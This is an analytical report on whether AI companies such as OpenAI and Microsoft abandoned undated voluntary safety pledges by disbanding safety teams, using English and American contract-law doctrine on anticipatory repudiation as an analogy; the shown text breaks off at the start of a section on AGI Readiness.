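# Disbanded AI safety teams as evidence that an undated pledge was abandoned

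## Undated safety pledges and the teams set up to carry them out

A voluntary AI safety pledge is an AI company's public promise to do something for safety that the law doesn't require. Since 2023 the leading developers have made many such promises, some on their own websites and some at the request of governments. Several set up teams to do the work, and some of those teams no longer exist. Critics tend to assume that when a company ends a team, it has abandoned the promise behind it. They may sometimes be right, but companies also reorganize staff for unrelated reasons, and it can be hard to tell from outside which has happened.

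The best-known pledges date from July 2023, when the White House secured eight commitments from seven companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Signatories faced no penalty for falling short, and nobody set up a way to monitor them. Some of the wording was also vague. The companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", for example, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had failed to do that. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the commitments lack "decidable criteria" for fulfilment, so they wrote 30 yes-or-no questions based on the text to score the 16 companies. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

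OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024, within the period those scores cover, and still scored highest. The scoring method makes this less surprising. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published about themselves, not press reports, and looked for signs that a company had done something since the start of 2023 to match each phrase of the commitments. Closing a team bears instead on whether the company has since stopped doing it.

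The promise to empower trust and safety teams is an undated pledge, a public promise of safety work with no date or measurable result that could show it had failed. Ordinarily, a promise is broken when its due date passes and the company has not delivered. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), a computer-science paper on checking obligations by software, defines this test precisely. An obligation is violated at a given moment if the condition that triggers it holds, no record exists of the required action, and the deadline has passed. Without a deadline, the third condition can never be met, so "in case the deadline is undefined, an obligation is never violated."

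An obligation without a deadline also never expires under this scheme. The missing date protects the companies from a finding of breach, but it also means they can't justify stopping work by claiming that the pledge has expired.

A single document often contains both dated and undated promises. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 organisations, again including Microsoft and OpenAI, undertook to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France, so anyone could check on that date whether they had done it. They also undertook to "continually invest" in their ability to assess and limit risk, and to assign "sufficient resources" to this work. The promise to invest has no deadline and so can never be overdue, and the signatories did not define "sufficient".

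OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made a pledge that falls between dated and undated. It promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years on the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. (Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run their models.) The four years end in July 2027, but OpenAI set no interim schedule, such as a share to be handed over by the end of the first year. On the wording alone, the company could spend almost nothing for three years and still claim to have time. Anyone who suspects before July 2027 that OpenAI has abandoned the pledge therefore needs evidence other than a missed deadline, and the most obvious evidence is what happened to the team.

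### What a dedicated team supplies

General promises need people to carry them out, which is the practical reason for having a team. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former member of the company's ethics and society team said colleagues would look at its AI principles and say "I don't know how this applies". The team's job was to show them how, and to write rules where none existed.

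Companies also cite safety teams to outsiders as evidence of good faith. Ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit in October 2023, OpenAI (2023) reported on its progress with the White House commitments and pointed to two new teams, Superalignment for the control of future systems and Preparedness for catastrophic risks from nearer-term models. Six weeks later, the head of Preparedness appeared before a US Senate forum. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) describes the company's work on catastrophic risk as something "we are driving with our Preparedness team". A company that uses a team as evidence in this way has little ground to object when outsiders treat the team's closure as evidence too, though how much weight the closure deserves is a separate question.

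One sociological theory holds that organisations under outside pressure build formal structures to gain legitimacy, whether or not daily practice changes. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on this theory and on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. On this view, a company could keep such a team for years mainly for appearance's sake.

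Even so, the teams did provide staff, though in small numbers. Microsoft's ethics and society team had roughly 30 people at its largest, in 2020, and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission, had seven at the end, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

A team can also hold a budget, which in AI research means compute as well as money. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), based on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies, found that teams backed by a sympathetic executive got funds and headcount, and could then take on expensive work such as building new datasets. When money grew tight, companies treated ethics work as optional and the teams had to scale back their plans.

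Superalignment had an unusually definite agenda, which was to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability that could work on alignment (getting AI systems to follow human intent), then check it and stress-test it. When OpenAI founded Preparedness in October 2023, it gave the team a standing task with no end date. The team would track and forecast dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves, and write and maintain the company's policy for handling them.

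Someone also has to be accountable for the work. OpenAI named Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to lead Superalignment and Mądry to lead Preparedness, so outsiders knew whom to ask. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) emphasized that regulators, reporters and the company's own staff can hold a named team to a decision after the fact.

Of these, a say over releases is the rarest. Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies with mature ethics programmes required reviews before launch and named people to approve each stage. Even there, reviewers had little power. One applied scientist, at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, was called in three months before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Where a veto does exist, it may belong to a body other than the safety team. At OpenAI in 2023,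 a joint board with Microsoft approved the release of models above a certain level of capability, so closing a safety team would not by itself have removed that check.

A team also builds working relationships, which never appear in an announcement. Both interview studies found that ethics staff got things done largely through people they knew in product teams. Reorganisations broke those ties. One intern Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. A company can therefore lose part of what a team could do even if it transfers every member.

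### Abandoned, badly carried out, or never meant

The complaint that a company "broke its safety promise" can refer to three different findings, and critics often run them together.

Abandoning a pledge means giving it up altogether, so a company that carries out its pledge late, poorly or in part has not abandoned it. A critic who alleges abandonment needs to show that the company once held to the pledge and then stopped.

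A company can perform poorly on a pledge without ever having changed course. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment's work, that the team had never received the promised compute. If they were right, OpenAI was not delivering ten months into a four-year pledge. That is a serious finding, but it doesn't show whether the company had dropped the pledge, was merely behind on it, or had never planned to provide the compute.

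Critics call that last possibility "ethics washing", a charge about what the company intended on the day of the announcement. Ali and colleagues distinguish two forms of decoupling, meaning a gap between what an organisation declares and what happens. In the first, the formal policy has little or no connection with daily work. This looks more like a pledge nobody meant. In the second, staff carry out the policy, but it has only a loose connection with the outcome it was supposed to produce. This looks more like a pledge that people meant but carried out badly.

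The fit is rough, though. A school principal can sincerely introduce a reform without being in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it, and the same may be true of a chief executive and a product team. Ali and colleagues thought "ethics washing" was too simple a description of what they saw, since individual workers did get changes made, if inconsistently. One of their interviewees, who complained that leaders gave too little support, conceded that there must have been some, because "otherwise, the team wouldn't have formed". This is only mild evidence against the charge that a pledge was empty from the start, because a company that wanted only good publicity might also form a team.

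Abandoning a pledge and carrying it out poorly are different charges, and answering them takes different evidence. If OpenAI showed that it was still spending a modest amount of compute on superalignment research, that would largely answer a charge of abandonment but not one of poor performance. Similarly, a critic who proves years of underfunding has not yet proved that the company gave up the work. Closing a team bears most directly on abandonment because it is a change with a specific date. But a company might also close a team that was doing the work badly in order to do it better elsewhere.

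### The inference and the usual reply

This report examines whether a company has given up an undated safety pledge when it closes the team it set up to carry out that pledge.

This reasoning resembles repudiation in contract law, where one side makes clear before the due date that it will not perform. Journalists and critics usually make the point more loosely. When OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, Fortune (2024) called it "a further sign of OpenAI's shifting focus on safety". Obsolete's *End of an Era* went further, calling the departure of the team's head, Miles Brundage, "yet another sign that OpenAI, as we knew it, is dead". Both remarks are about the company's general direction, which can change a lot without the company giving up any particular promise. Neither shows that OpenAI abandoned a pledge until someone identifies the pledge and connects the team to it.

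The companies' standard reply, the absorption claim, is that the work continues in other teams. OpenAI said it would integrate Superalignment's work more deeply with its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Google and Meta had also dispersed safety or responsibility staff, and both argued that the work is better done throughout a company than in a separate team. This argument has some merit. An otherwise critical TNW article conceded that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may catch more.

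Critics answer that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work resources and a say in decisions. The two sides disagree largely about how much of what a team provides remains after its work moves elsewhere. The staff often remain, at least at first. In the disputed case of Preparedness, TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job, but concluded that no single team still had a complete view.

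Two companies account for the five cases, the last of which OpenAI denies:

- **March 2023:** Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, as Platformer reported.
- **May 2024:** OpenAI ended Superalignment as a separate team, as Axios reported.
- **October 2024:** OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for human-level AI, as its head announced in Brundage's *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*.
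- **February 2026:** OpenAI's disbanding of Mission Alignment became public, a date that comes from Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*.
- **End of July 2026:** OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, according to a Financial Times report that TNW relayed and OpenAI disputes.

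## When contract law treats a promise as given up before it is due

English and American courts sometimes find that a person has broken a contract before performance was due. They call this repudiation, or anticipatory breach. AI safety pledges are mostly not contracts, and no court is likely to apply these rules to them. But the judges who made the rules had to distinguish an abandoned promise from one that only looked doubtful, while the promisor could still say there was plenty of time. Anyone watching an AI company close a safety team faces much the same problem.

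### A breach before anything is due

In April 1852 Edgar de la Tour hired Albert Hochster as a courier, a paid attendant for travellers, to go round Europe with him for three months from 1 June at £10 a month. On 11 May De la Tour wrote that he had changed his mind, and he refused to pay compensation. Hochster sued on 22 May and soon found another post on equally good terms, though it didn't start until July. De la Tour's lawyers argued that he had not yet broken his promise when Hochster sued, because the job was not due to start until 1 June.

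The Court of Queen's Bench ruled for Hochster in *Hochster v De La Tour* (1853). Lord Campbell started from older cases in which courts had let people sue before a promise was due. A man who promised to marry one woman and then married another was liable at once, and so was a seller who delivered the promised goods to someone else. Campbell didn't think the impossibility of keeping the promise fully explained these results, since the wife might die or the seller might buy the goods back before the date came. He suggested that two people who contract for a future date also implicitly promise not to do anything inconsistent with the contract in the meantime. On that view, De la Tour broke the implied promise in May, whatever he might have done in June. Campbell also thought it would be wasteful to make Hochster wait until June to sue, because he would have had to turn down other work and equip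 himself for a tour that his employer had already called off.

Many lawyers have found this unconvincing. Mitchell (2008), in *Hochster v De La Tour (1853)*, recounts how an English court rejected the rule in 1870. The leading judgment said that if someone agrees in 1870 to pay £1,000 on 1 January 1871, to call the contract broken before 1871 "is simply to utter an untruth". A higher court restored the rule in 1872. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, an American treatise, objected that the rule enlarges a promise without the promisor's consent, by making him answer now for something he undertook to do later. Anderson (1956), in *Repudiation of Contract*, a survey of US cases since 1932, doubted that people make Campbell's implied promise. Anderson added that if they did, there would be no need for a special doctrine, presumably because breaking the implied promise would be an ordinary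 breach.

The 1870 objection applies to some criticism of AI companies. OpenAI's compute pledge runs until July 2027, so a critic who says the company has already broken it is arguably wrong. The critic can more safely say that OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, because people can give up a plan well before it is due.

### Refusing to perform, and becoming unable to

American courts recognise two basic ways to repudiate a contract. The New York Court of Appeals took them from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, in *Norcon Power Partners, L.P. v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corp* (1998). In the first, the promisor tells the promisee, the person to whom it owes the promise, that it will commit a breach serious enough to support a claim for loss of the whole contract. In the second, called self-disablement, the promisor commits a "voluntary affirmative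 act" that leaves it "unable or apparently unable to perform" without such a breach.

For sales of goods, most US states use the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Under the official comment on its section 2-610, which the D.C. Council (1963) publishes with the text, a party can give up a promise early through an act that shows "a clear determination not to continue", even if the act does not make performance "literally and utterly impossible". The expected breach must also be one that "substantially impairs the value of the contract" to the other side.

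Anderson collected examples of repudiation by conduct. In one, the boxer Braddock agreed to fight Schmeling on 3 June and later agreed to fight Joe Louis on 22 June, and a court remarked that no heavyweight could complete two title fights within nineteen days. In another, a company that held a 99-year lease dissolved itself. In the most common case, a seller conveys the promised land or goods to somebody else, which courts treat as repudiation almost automatically.

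One of the exceptions is the closest legal parallel to the absorption claim. A landowner agreed to sell land to a buyer, then transferred title to a corporation, apparently as part of a refinancing. The court found no repudiation because the corporation had offered to convey the land to the buyer and was able and willing to do so. Similarly, a company that says other teams have taken over a closed team's work needs those teams to be able and willing to do it.

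The promisor must also have chosen to disable itself. Anderson found no US case since 1932 in which a court called something a repudiation without also finding it wilful, and argued that an honest statement that performance has become impossible is not a repudiation. On this reasoning, a company whose safety staff resign has not disabled itself, at least until it decides not to replace them.

English judges classify these cases a little differently. In *Nitrate Corporation of Chile Ltd v Pansuiza Compania de Navegacion SA (Hermosa)*, a dispute over a leaking cargo ship, Donaldson (1982) distinguished an evident intention not to perform from action that will make performance impossible. For the first, called renunciation, a court asks whether a reasonable person in the promisee's position would have regarded the refusal as clear and absolute.

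Inability is a question of fact. The party who alleges it must prove it on the balance of probabilities, according to LawTeacher's *Alfred Toepfer International v Itex*. In that case a buyer's customers had nominated a ship that couldn't load the whole cargo, and the court did not think this showed the buyer was unable to perform. But if a promisor announces that it can't perform, the promisee may act on the announcement without proving that the inability would have lasted. That rule comes from a 1957 judgment quoted in Alexi's *The law of renunciation*.

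Outsiders can seldom prove what an AI company is able to do, so the word "apparently" makes the American test easier for them to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A company that has closed its only dedicated team may well look unable to do the work even if the same researchers are continuing it in another department.

Donaldson also pointed out that a subcontractor's refusal to perform is not a refusal by the main contractor, who can usually hire someone else. The subcontractor's refusal matters only if the contract requires that particular subcontractor and nobody can compel it to perform. By the same reasoning, a departing safety researcher who says the work is over is not refusing on the company's behalf, though the remark may be excellent evidence of what happened inside it.

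### How clear a refusal must be

Two New York courts disagreed about whether a buyer had disavowed a contract by suing over it. The buyer had agreed to purchase a waterfront site on Staten Island. About a month before the final closing date, it sued to undo amendments that had raised the price. Acosta (2016), in *Princes Point LLC v Muss Dev. L.L.C*, held for an intermediate court that such a suit "unequivocally evinces" an intent to disavow the contract, and let the sellers keep a down payment of almost $4 million. The state's highest court reversed. Fahey (2017), in *Princes Point LLC v Muss Dev. L.L.C*, wrote that a refusal must be "positive and unequivocal". Asking a judge for permission to avoid an obligation, as the buyer had, is different from refusing to perform whatever the judge decides.

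English courts have been just as reluctant to treat bad financial news as a refusal to perform. Mitchell describes a bank that stopped all payments, and a debtor that called its creditors together, showed them a bleak financial statement and asked for more time. Neither had renounced its contracts. In a 1980 case, a company wrote a letter detailing all its failed attempts to raise the money it needed, but said it would keep trying. The judge thought that even this "hope, however forlorn" was inconsistent with a final refusal.

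Having time left to perform can also protect a promisor. In another of Mitchell's cases, a merchant who had hired a ship refused to supply a cargo on the first of several days the contract allowed for loading. His refusal looked like a renunciation, but he still had the remaining days to supply the cargo.

The case Williston found hardest to accept concerned a cargo of ice. The defendants had taken the ice and agreed to return the same quantity the next season, which closed in September 1880. In July they wrote that they "must, therefore, decline to ship the ice" that season. They offered to pay fifty cents a ton, or to send ice once the market price, then five dollars a ton, fell to that level. The US Supreme Court held that this was not a repudiation, because the refusal came with an alternative. Williston thought it was obvious that the price was very unlikely to fall ninety per cent in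 two months.

Silence and delay are even weaker evidence of repudiation. Anderson reports that an employer who said nothing when asked about unpaid salary had not repudiated. Nor had a man who promised to make a will containing a particular bequest and had not done so six years later. Much poor conduct also falls short of repudiation under English law. A court asks whether the accused party's conduct, viewed objectively, amounts to a decision to "abandon and refuse to perform" the contract, according to an Estates Gazette report of a property appeal.

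A practical reason for this caution is that a promisee who concludes too soon that the other side has repudiated, and stops performing, becomes the one in breach. Flygare, in *Anticipatory Repudiation*, gives the example of a nursing home whose television supplier asked for forms that the contract didn't mention. The nursing home took this as a sign that the supplier was backing out and suspended its own performance. The court held that the nursing home, not the supplier, had repudiated.

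Under these standards, it is very hard to show from an AI company's words alone that it has abandoned a pledge. When OpenAI ended Superalignment as a separate team, it said it would integrate the work more deeply with its research. OpenAI was saying that the work would continue, so a reasonable listener could not take the statement as a clear and absolute refusal. A company that closes a team and never mentions the pledge again hasn't refused either. For most closures, then, a claim of abandonment has to rest on what the company did.

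### Promises with no fixed date

In 1846, seven years before the courier's case, the same English court decided two disputes over promises with no set date for performance. Mitchell quotes from the reports of both.

In *Short v Stone*, a man had promised to marry a woman within a reasonable time after she asked him to. He married someone else, and the plaintiff never asked. His lawyers argued that he owed her nothing without a request, and that by the time she made one his wife might have died, leaving him free to marry her. The court rejected both arguments. It held that the couple had meant to marry "in the state in which the parties respectively are at that time", that is, while single. By marrying another woman, he broke a promise to stay single and excused the plaintiff from making a request that had become pointless.

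A different court reached the same result on similar facts in *Caines v Smith*, but its reasoning may be more useful for judging pledges. The judge asked why anyone should presume that the wife would die in time, and said it was more sensible to presume "the continuance of the present state of things". A promisor who has made himself unable to perform can't escape liability by pointing to an event that might restore his ability, unless there is reason to expect that event. But as Mitchell notes, this reasoning would make it hard to find a breach if the wife had in fact died. In *Short v Stone* the breach was the marriage itself, so the wife's death would have changed nothing.

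The other 1846 case, *Lovelock v Franklyn*, came three days after *Short v Stone*. The defendant had agreed to transfer his interest in a house if the plaintiff paid him £140 at any time within seven years. He transferred the whole interest to a third party, and the court held that this broke the contract immediately. The plaintiff could have paid on any day of the seven years, so the defendant had to be ready on all of them. Lord Denman contrasted this with a promise to sell on a fixed future date, where a seller who disposed of the property early might not be in breach because he "had the means of rehabilitating himself" before that date.

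On Denman's reasoning, a fixed date helps the promisor, because he can lose the ability to perform and regain it before the date, whereas a promisor with no date must stay able to perform all the time. Mitchell points out that this remark fits badly with other decisions. In *Ford v Tiley* (1827), a man had promised to lease a pub to the plaintiff as soon as he got possession of it, which should have been at midsummer 1827. Two years before that, he gave the existing tenants a new 23-year lease. The court let the plaintiff sue without waiting, because although the tenants might have surrendered their lease in time, that was "not to be expected". Still, nobody seems to have doubted the result in *Lovelock* itself.

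Williston thought *Hochster* was wrongly reasoned, but he had far less trouble with promises that fall due on request. If the promisor has already said he will ignore the request, he loses nothing when a court excuses the other side from making it. A fixed date is different, because nobody can prevent it from arriving or make it arrive sooner. Williston thought nearly all the English cases before *Hochster* fitted this explanation. *Short v Stone* was the possible exception, because the promisor had also bargained for a "reasonable time" after the request.

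American courts treated undated promises to marry in much the same way. *Cole v. Holliday* reads such a promise as one to marry within a reasonable time, upon request. The plaintiff must prove the request, unless the defendant has made himself unable to keep the promise by marrying someone else. *Kelley v. Brennan* likewise accepts that a plaintiff may need to show an offer and a refusal, with the same exception. So someone holding an undated promise had to ask and be refused, or show that the promisor had made asking useless.

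Anderson describes an American case in which the sellers of a house promised to hand it over as soon as they "have found a suitable place to live". They apparently searched for over two years without success, and the buyers did not sue. When the sellers began making permanent improvements to the house, the buyers went to court at once, and the judges called the sellers' conduct an "obvious and express repudiation". The delay was consistent with keeping an open-ended promise, but the improvements made sense only if the sellers meant to stay.

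British courts still use the marriage cases. In the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Duval v 11-13 Randolph Crescent Ltd* (2020), a landlord had promised each leaseholder in a block of flats that, if asked, it would enforce a ban on damaging structural work by the others. It then proposed to license one of them to remove much of a load-bearing wall before anyone could ask it to enforce the ban. The court held that the landlord had implicitly promised not to put it out of its power to enforce the ban.

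Conditional promises of this kind are common in AI safety. Suppose a company promises to hold back a model if tests show it to be dangerous. By the reasoning in *Duval*, it has also promised to remain able to run the tests, and it could break that promise long before any dangerous model exists. The Seoul signatories' promise to "continually invest" in assessing risk looks even more like *Lovelock*, since it applies every day. OpenAI's compute pledge fits less well, because it has an end date and no outsider could demand a share on any given day before then. OpenAI is therefore closer to Denman's seller with a fixed date, who may still have time to put things right.

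### Asking for assurance, and taking a repudiation back

A promisee may have reason to doubt a promise that the other party hasn't clearly repudiated, and the New York judges considered such a case in *Norcon*. Niagara Mohawk, a utility, had contracted in 1989 to buy electricity from Norcon for 25 years. If it overpaid in the middle years, Norcon would have to make up the difference later. In 1994 the utility calculated that the balance in its favour would exceed $610 million and demanded proof that Norcon would be able to repay it. Norcon hadn't refused to perform, and repayment was years away. The utility could keep paying and risk larger losses, or stop and risk being found in breach itself.

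For sales of goods, section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a party with "reasonable grounds for insecurity" make a written demand for adequate assurance that the other side will perform. Where commercially reasonable, the party may suspend its own performance until it receives that assurance. If the other side doesn't provide it within a reasonable time of no more than 30 days, the failure counts as a repudiation. The *Restatement* has a similar rule for contracts in general, without the 30-day limit.

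The New York court allowed the utility's demand but declined to adopt the rule for every contract. It limited its answer to long-term commercial contracts between companies, where the contract is too complex for the parties to have foreseen every safeguard they might need. Other states have gone further. West Virginia's court has not gone as far, treating a failure to give assurance as at most "some evidence of repudiation". English law has no general rule of this kind.

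Without such a rule, the promisor can decline to answer. Williston states flatly that a party has no duty to reply to inquiries about its future performance. Judges may still draw conclusions from how it replies. In *SK Shipping (S) Pte Ltd v Petroexport Ltd*, Flaux (2009) heard evidence about an oil trader that had hired a ship and then avoided the owner's questions about whether it meant to use it. The trader's negotiator explained that he found such questions irritating. Flaux didn't believe him, and observed that a company that could still use the ship, and meant to, could very easily have said so. According to The In-House Lawyer's *Courts clarify law on anticipatory breach*, he nevertheless did not find that performance had become impossible, and then considered renunciation separately.

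Anyone can put a similar question to an AI company, as a group of US senators did in a 2024 letter to OpenAI, but they can't impose a 30-day limit or suspend anything in return. West Virginia's position seems about right for a public pledge: an evasive answer to a fair and specific question is some evidence that the company has given the pledge up, and a detailed answer is evidence that it hasn't. A fair question is limited to what the company promised, as a promisee's question is in contract law, so a critic who demands the reinstatement of a team that no pledge mentioned is asking for something new.

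Flygare explains that section 2-611 of the Code also lets a promisor retract a repudiation until its performance falls due, provided the other side has not yet materially changed its position. The promisor can no longer retract once the promisee has cancelled the contract or found a substitute. The defence in *Hochster* wanted a more generous rule, under which De la Tour could have changed his mind at any time up to 1 June. Campbell found it strange that a man who had absolutely renounced a contract should object to the other party believing him.

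An undated pledge never reaches the first of the Code's limits. A company that closed a safety team in 2024 could still revive the pledge behind it years later, and if it restored the people and resources, an outsider would have good reason to treat the promise as standing again. The company could still be accused of interrupting the pledge, which is less serious than abandoning it but may still matter if the company released several new models in the meantime.

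### The objection that a pledge is not a contract

An obvious objection is that OpenAI and Microsoft did not sign contracts with the public. As a rule, courts enforce a promise only if the promisee gave or promised something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. OpenAI asked for nothing in return for its compute pledge, and it is hard to say who the promisee would be. De la Tour's letter went to one identifiable man, Hochster, who could choose whether to treat the contract as over or hold De la Tour to it. The public can't make that choice, and no member of it could easily show a loss.

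A narrower legal difficulty is that the public owes AI companies nothing under their pledges. Anderson reported in 1956 that US courts still confined anticipatory breach to contracts in which both sides had something left to do. The formula in *Norcon* partly reflects this restriction, since the repudiation must come "before" all of the consideration "has been fulfilled". The restriction fits the doctrine's purpose. Hochster, the courier, needed a quick answer because he was holding himself ready and turning down work, but a promisee who has nothing left to do can usually wait until the due date and sue then. Even a court that somehow found a contract in the pledges might well tell the public to wait.

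This objection is correct about the law, and critics overreach when they say OpenAI "repudiated" a pledge to suggest legal wrongdoing. But waiting may still harm those who rely on the pledge. A government that held off legislating because companies had made voluntary commitments is relying on them somewhat as Hochster relied on his engagement, and so is a researcher who turned down other jobs to join a safety team. They have to decide now whether to keep relying on the promise, because an undated pledge has no later day on which the answer will become obvious.

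Whether someone has given up a promise depends on their words and conduct, while the rules about consideration and promisees determine only who can sue. Campbell imagined De la Tour setting sail for Australia shortly before the tour of Europe was due to begin. If a friend had offered to join the tour without pay and then boarded the same ship, no court would hear a complaint, but everyone would conclude that the friend had abandoned the tour too. The tests that judges developed for interpreting such conduct are useful outside court because they come from long experience of people drawing that conclusion too quickly.

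Some features of the doctrine shouldn't apply outside court. Under the rule in Donaldson, a court looks at the promisor's conduct as it appeared when the promisee ended the contract, and mostly ignores what happened afterwards. That is fair to a promisee who had to decide at the time, but someone assessing in 2026 what a company did in 2024 has no reason to ignore the two years in between. Courts must also say yes or no, because money depends on it, whereas an outside observer can say "probably". Unlike the nursing home, a critic who misreads a closure doesn't become liable for damages, so critics have less need to be nearly certain before they say anything. An unfair accusation can still harm the company, which is a reason to keep the standard well above suspicion.

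With those changes, it is fair to say that a company has abandoned an undated pledge if it has plainly said so, or if it has chosen to do something that apparently leaves it unable to keep the pledge and cannot show that it still can. Failure to answer reasonable questions strengthens either case but would rarely be enough alone. Delay, underfunding and low staff morale do not meet this standard, though they may deserve criticism on other grounds.

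Since companies almost never announce that they are giving up on safety, most of the argument will be about the second possibility. Closing a team is a voluntary act, but it leaves the company unable to keep its pledge only if the pledge depended on that team. Courts face a similar difficulty when a firm closes a business and someone claims the firm had promised to keep it open.

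## Deciding whether the team was part of the promise

To find out whether a pledge depended on a team, a critic should check the pledge's exact wording, when it was made, and who made it before looking into what happened to the staff.

In its Superalignment pledge, OpenAI offered 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*, a CNBC report, describes the commitment as "20% of its computing power". That would be a much larger promise if OpenAI's computing power grew after 2023. A critic who relied on the paraphrase could accuse the company of breaking a promise it never made.

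A critic who knows when a company made a pledge can tell which teams it could have had in mind. OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. It set up the AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams years later, so nobody can fairly read the Charter as a promise to keep either of them. The critic can also check whether the company openly replaced the pledge with another before it closed the team.

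A chief executive or an official company document can commit the company, but a researcher describing what a team hopes to achieve usually can't, and neither can a reporter summarising the team's purpose. Critics often quote a departing employee's view of what the company stood for, which may be accurate without matching anything the company promised.

### Three places a team can have in a pledge

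The company may have promised the team itself, promised some piece of work and named the team as the means of doing it, or promised the work without mentioning the team that ended up doing it. A closure proves something different in each case. English courts have dealt with closely similar situations, in which a business shut down or changed hands in the middle of a contract.

Suppose a company pledges, "We will keep a separate team of at least ten people working full time on biological risk." The company has promised the team itself, so closing it breaks the pledge that day, even if all ten people continue the same research in other departments. A critic still has to show that the team really closed and that the company formed no equivalent, but needn't show that the research suffered.

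*Co-operative Insurance Society v Argyll Stores*, which the House of Lords decided in 1997, concerned a promise like this. Argyll, a supermarket chain, had a 35-year lease in a Sheffield shopping centre and had promised to keep its shop open during the usual trading hours. The shop lost money, and Argyll closed it in 1995 with about 19 years left on the lease. Argyll had sensible business reasons for closing, but they had no bearing on whether it had kept its promise, and it admitted that it had broken the lease. The only dispute was over the remedy. The Lords refused to make Argyll reopen the shop, which left the landlord to claim damages.

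Few AI companies have promised anything so definite. The White House commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" comes closest, but it refers to teams in general. A company could close one such team, give another more authority, and plausibly say it had kept its promise.

The invented pledge could instead read, "Our Model Testing team will examine every major model for dangerous abilities before we release it." The public presumably cares most about the testing, but the company has also told them who will do it. If it closes the team, it can no longer keep the promise as worded. Whether it has given up anything important depends on why the choice of team mattered.

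The judges in *Planché v Colburn* (1831) considered a similar point. Two publishers had hired the writer James Planché, for £100, to write a volume on costume and ancient armour for a series called the Juvenile Library. They dropped the series after he had written part of it. They objected that he had never delivered a manuscript, but the court held that he didn't have to and let him keep the £50 a jury had awarded him. One judge, Bosanquet, explained that the parties had agreed on publication in a particular form. If Planché had handed over his text after the series ended, the publishers might have published it in a way that hurt his reputation, or not at all.

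The series mattered to Planché because a book written for children could look foolish on its own. A testing team might matter to the public because its members don't report to the manager who wants to launch the model. Giving the tests to that manager's staff would remove much of the pledge's value, but giving them to another equally independent group would change the method and keep the substance. So when a company closes a team that it named in a pledge, we can fairly presume that the pledge is at risk until the company identifies a proper substitute. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge is probably the nearest real example, since the company announced the compute and the team together.

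Finally, the company might have made the promise without mentioning the team: "We will examine every major model for dangerous abilities before we release it." It could then close its Model Testing team without breaking the promise, as long as somebody competent examines each model before release. The closure is a reason to ask who does the tests, but by itself it is very weak evidence that the company abandoned the promise.

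A company that promised testing in general terms can't later claim that the promise ended when it disbanded its testing team. The Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning in *Turner v Goldsmith* (1891). A shirt manufacturer had agreed to employ a travelling salesman on commission for five years, selling goods that the firm "manufactured or sold". After about two years the factory burned down, and the owner did not restart the business. He argued that the agreement had ended with the factory. The court awarded the salesman damages because the owner had promised five years' employment and the goods did not have to come from that factory.

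*Rhodes v Forwood* (1876) had the opposite result. A colliery owner appointed a firm as his sole agents for selling his coal in Liverpool for seven years. After about four years he sold the colliery, and the agents sued for the commission they would have earned. The House of Lords held that he had not broken the contract. He had promised to use no other agents in Liverpool, but he had not promised to send any coal there, and he could have sold all of it elsewhere. The agents had presumably assumed that the colliery would keep supplying them, but the Lords did not treat that assumption as a promise by the owner.

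The salesman and the agents both lost their income when a business stopped, and both had years left on their contracts. The salesman won because his employer had promised him a job, while the agents had only a promise about whatever coal reached them. Anyone who depends on someone else's business as the agents did takes the risk that it will close. Commercial agents now have a statutory right to compensation for the value of a lost agency, but they still bear some of that risk. CMS's *House of Lords rules on approach to commercial agents’ compensation* reports that Lord Hoffmann endorsed a decision giving an agent nothing, because the principal had gone out of business and nobody would have paid for the agency.

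Many complaints about closed safety teams resemble the agents' complaint in *Rhodes*. Staff and outsiders saw a team doing valuable work and assumed the company would keep it. An assumption the company never confirmed is not a pledge, even if the work was valuable and the company behaved badly.

A company that cites a named team as proof that it is keeping a general promise, as OpenAI did with Preparedness, has not promised to keep the team forever. But once it closes the team, its explanation of how it is keeping the promise is out of date, and outsiders can reasonably ask for a new one.

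### AGI Readiness

OpenAI attached no measurable pledge to its AGI Readiness team. The company defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to NBC DFW, the team advised OpenAI on its own capacity to handle increasingly powerful AI and on the world's readiness to manage it.

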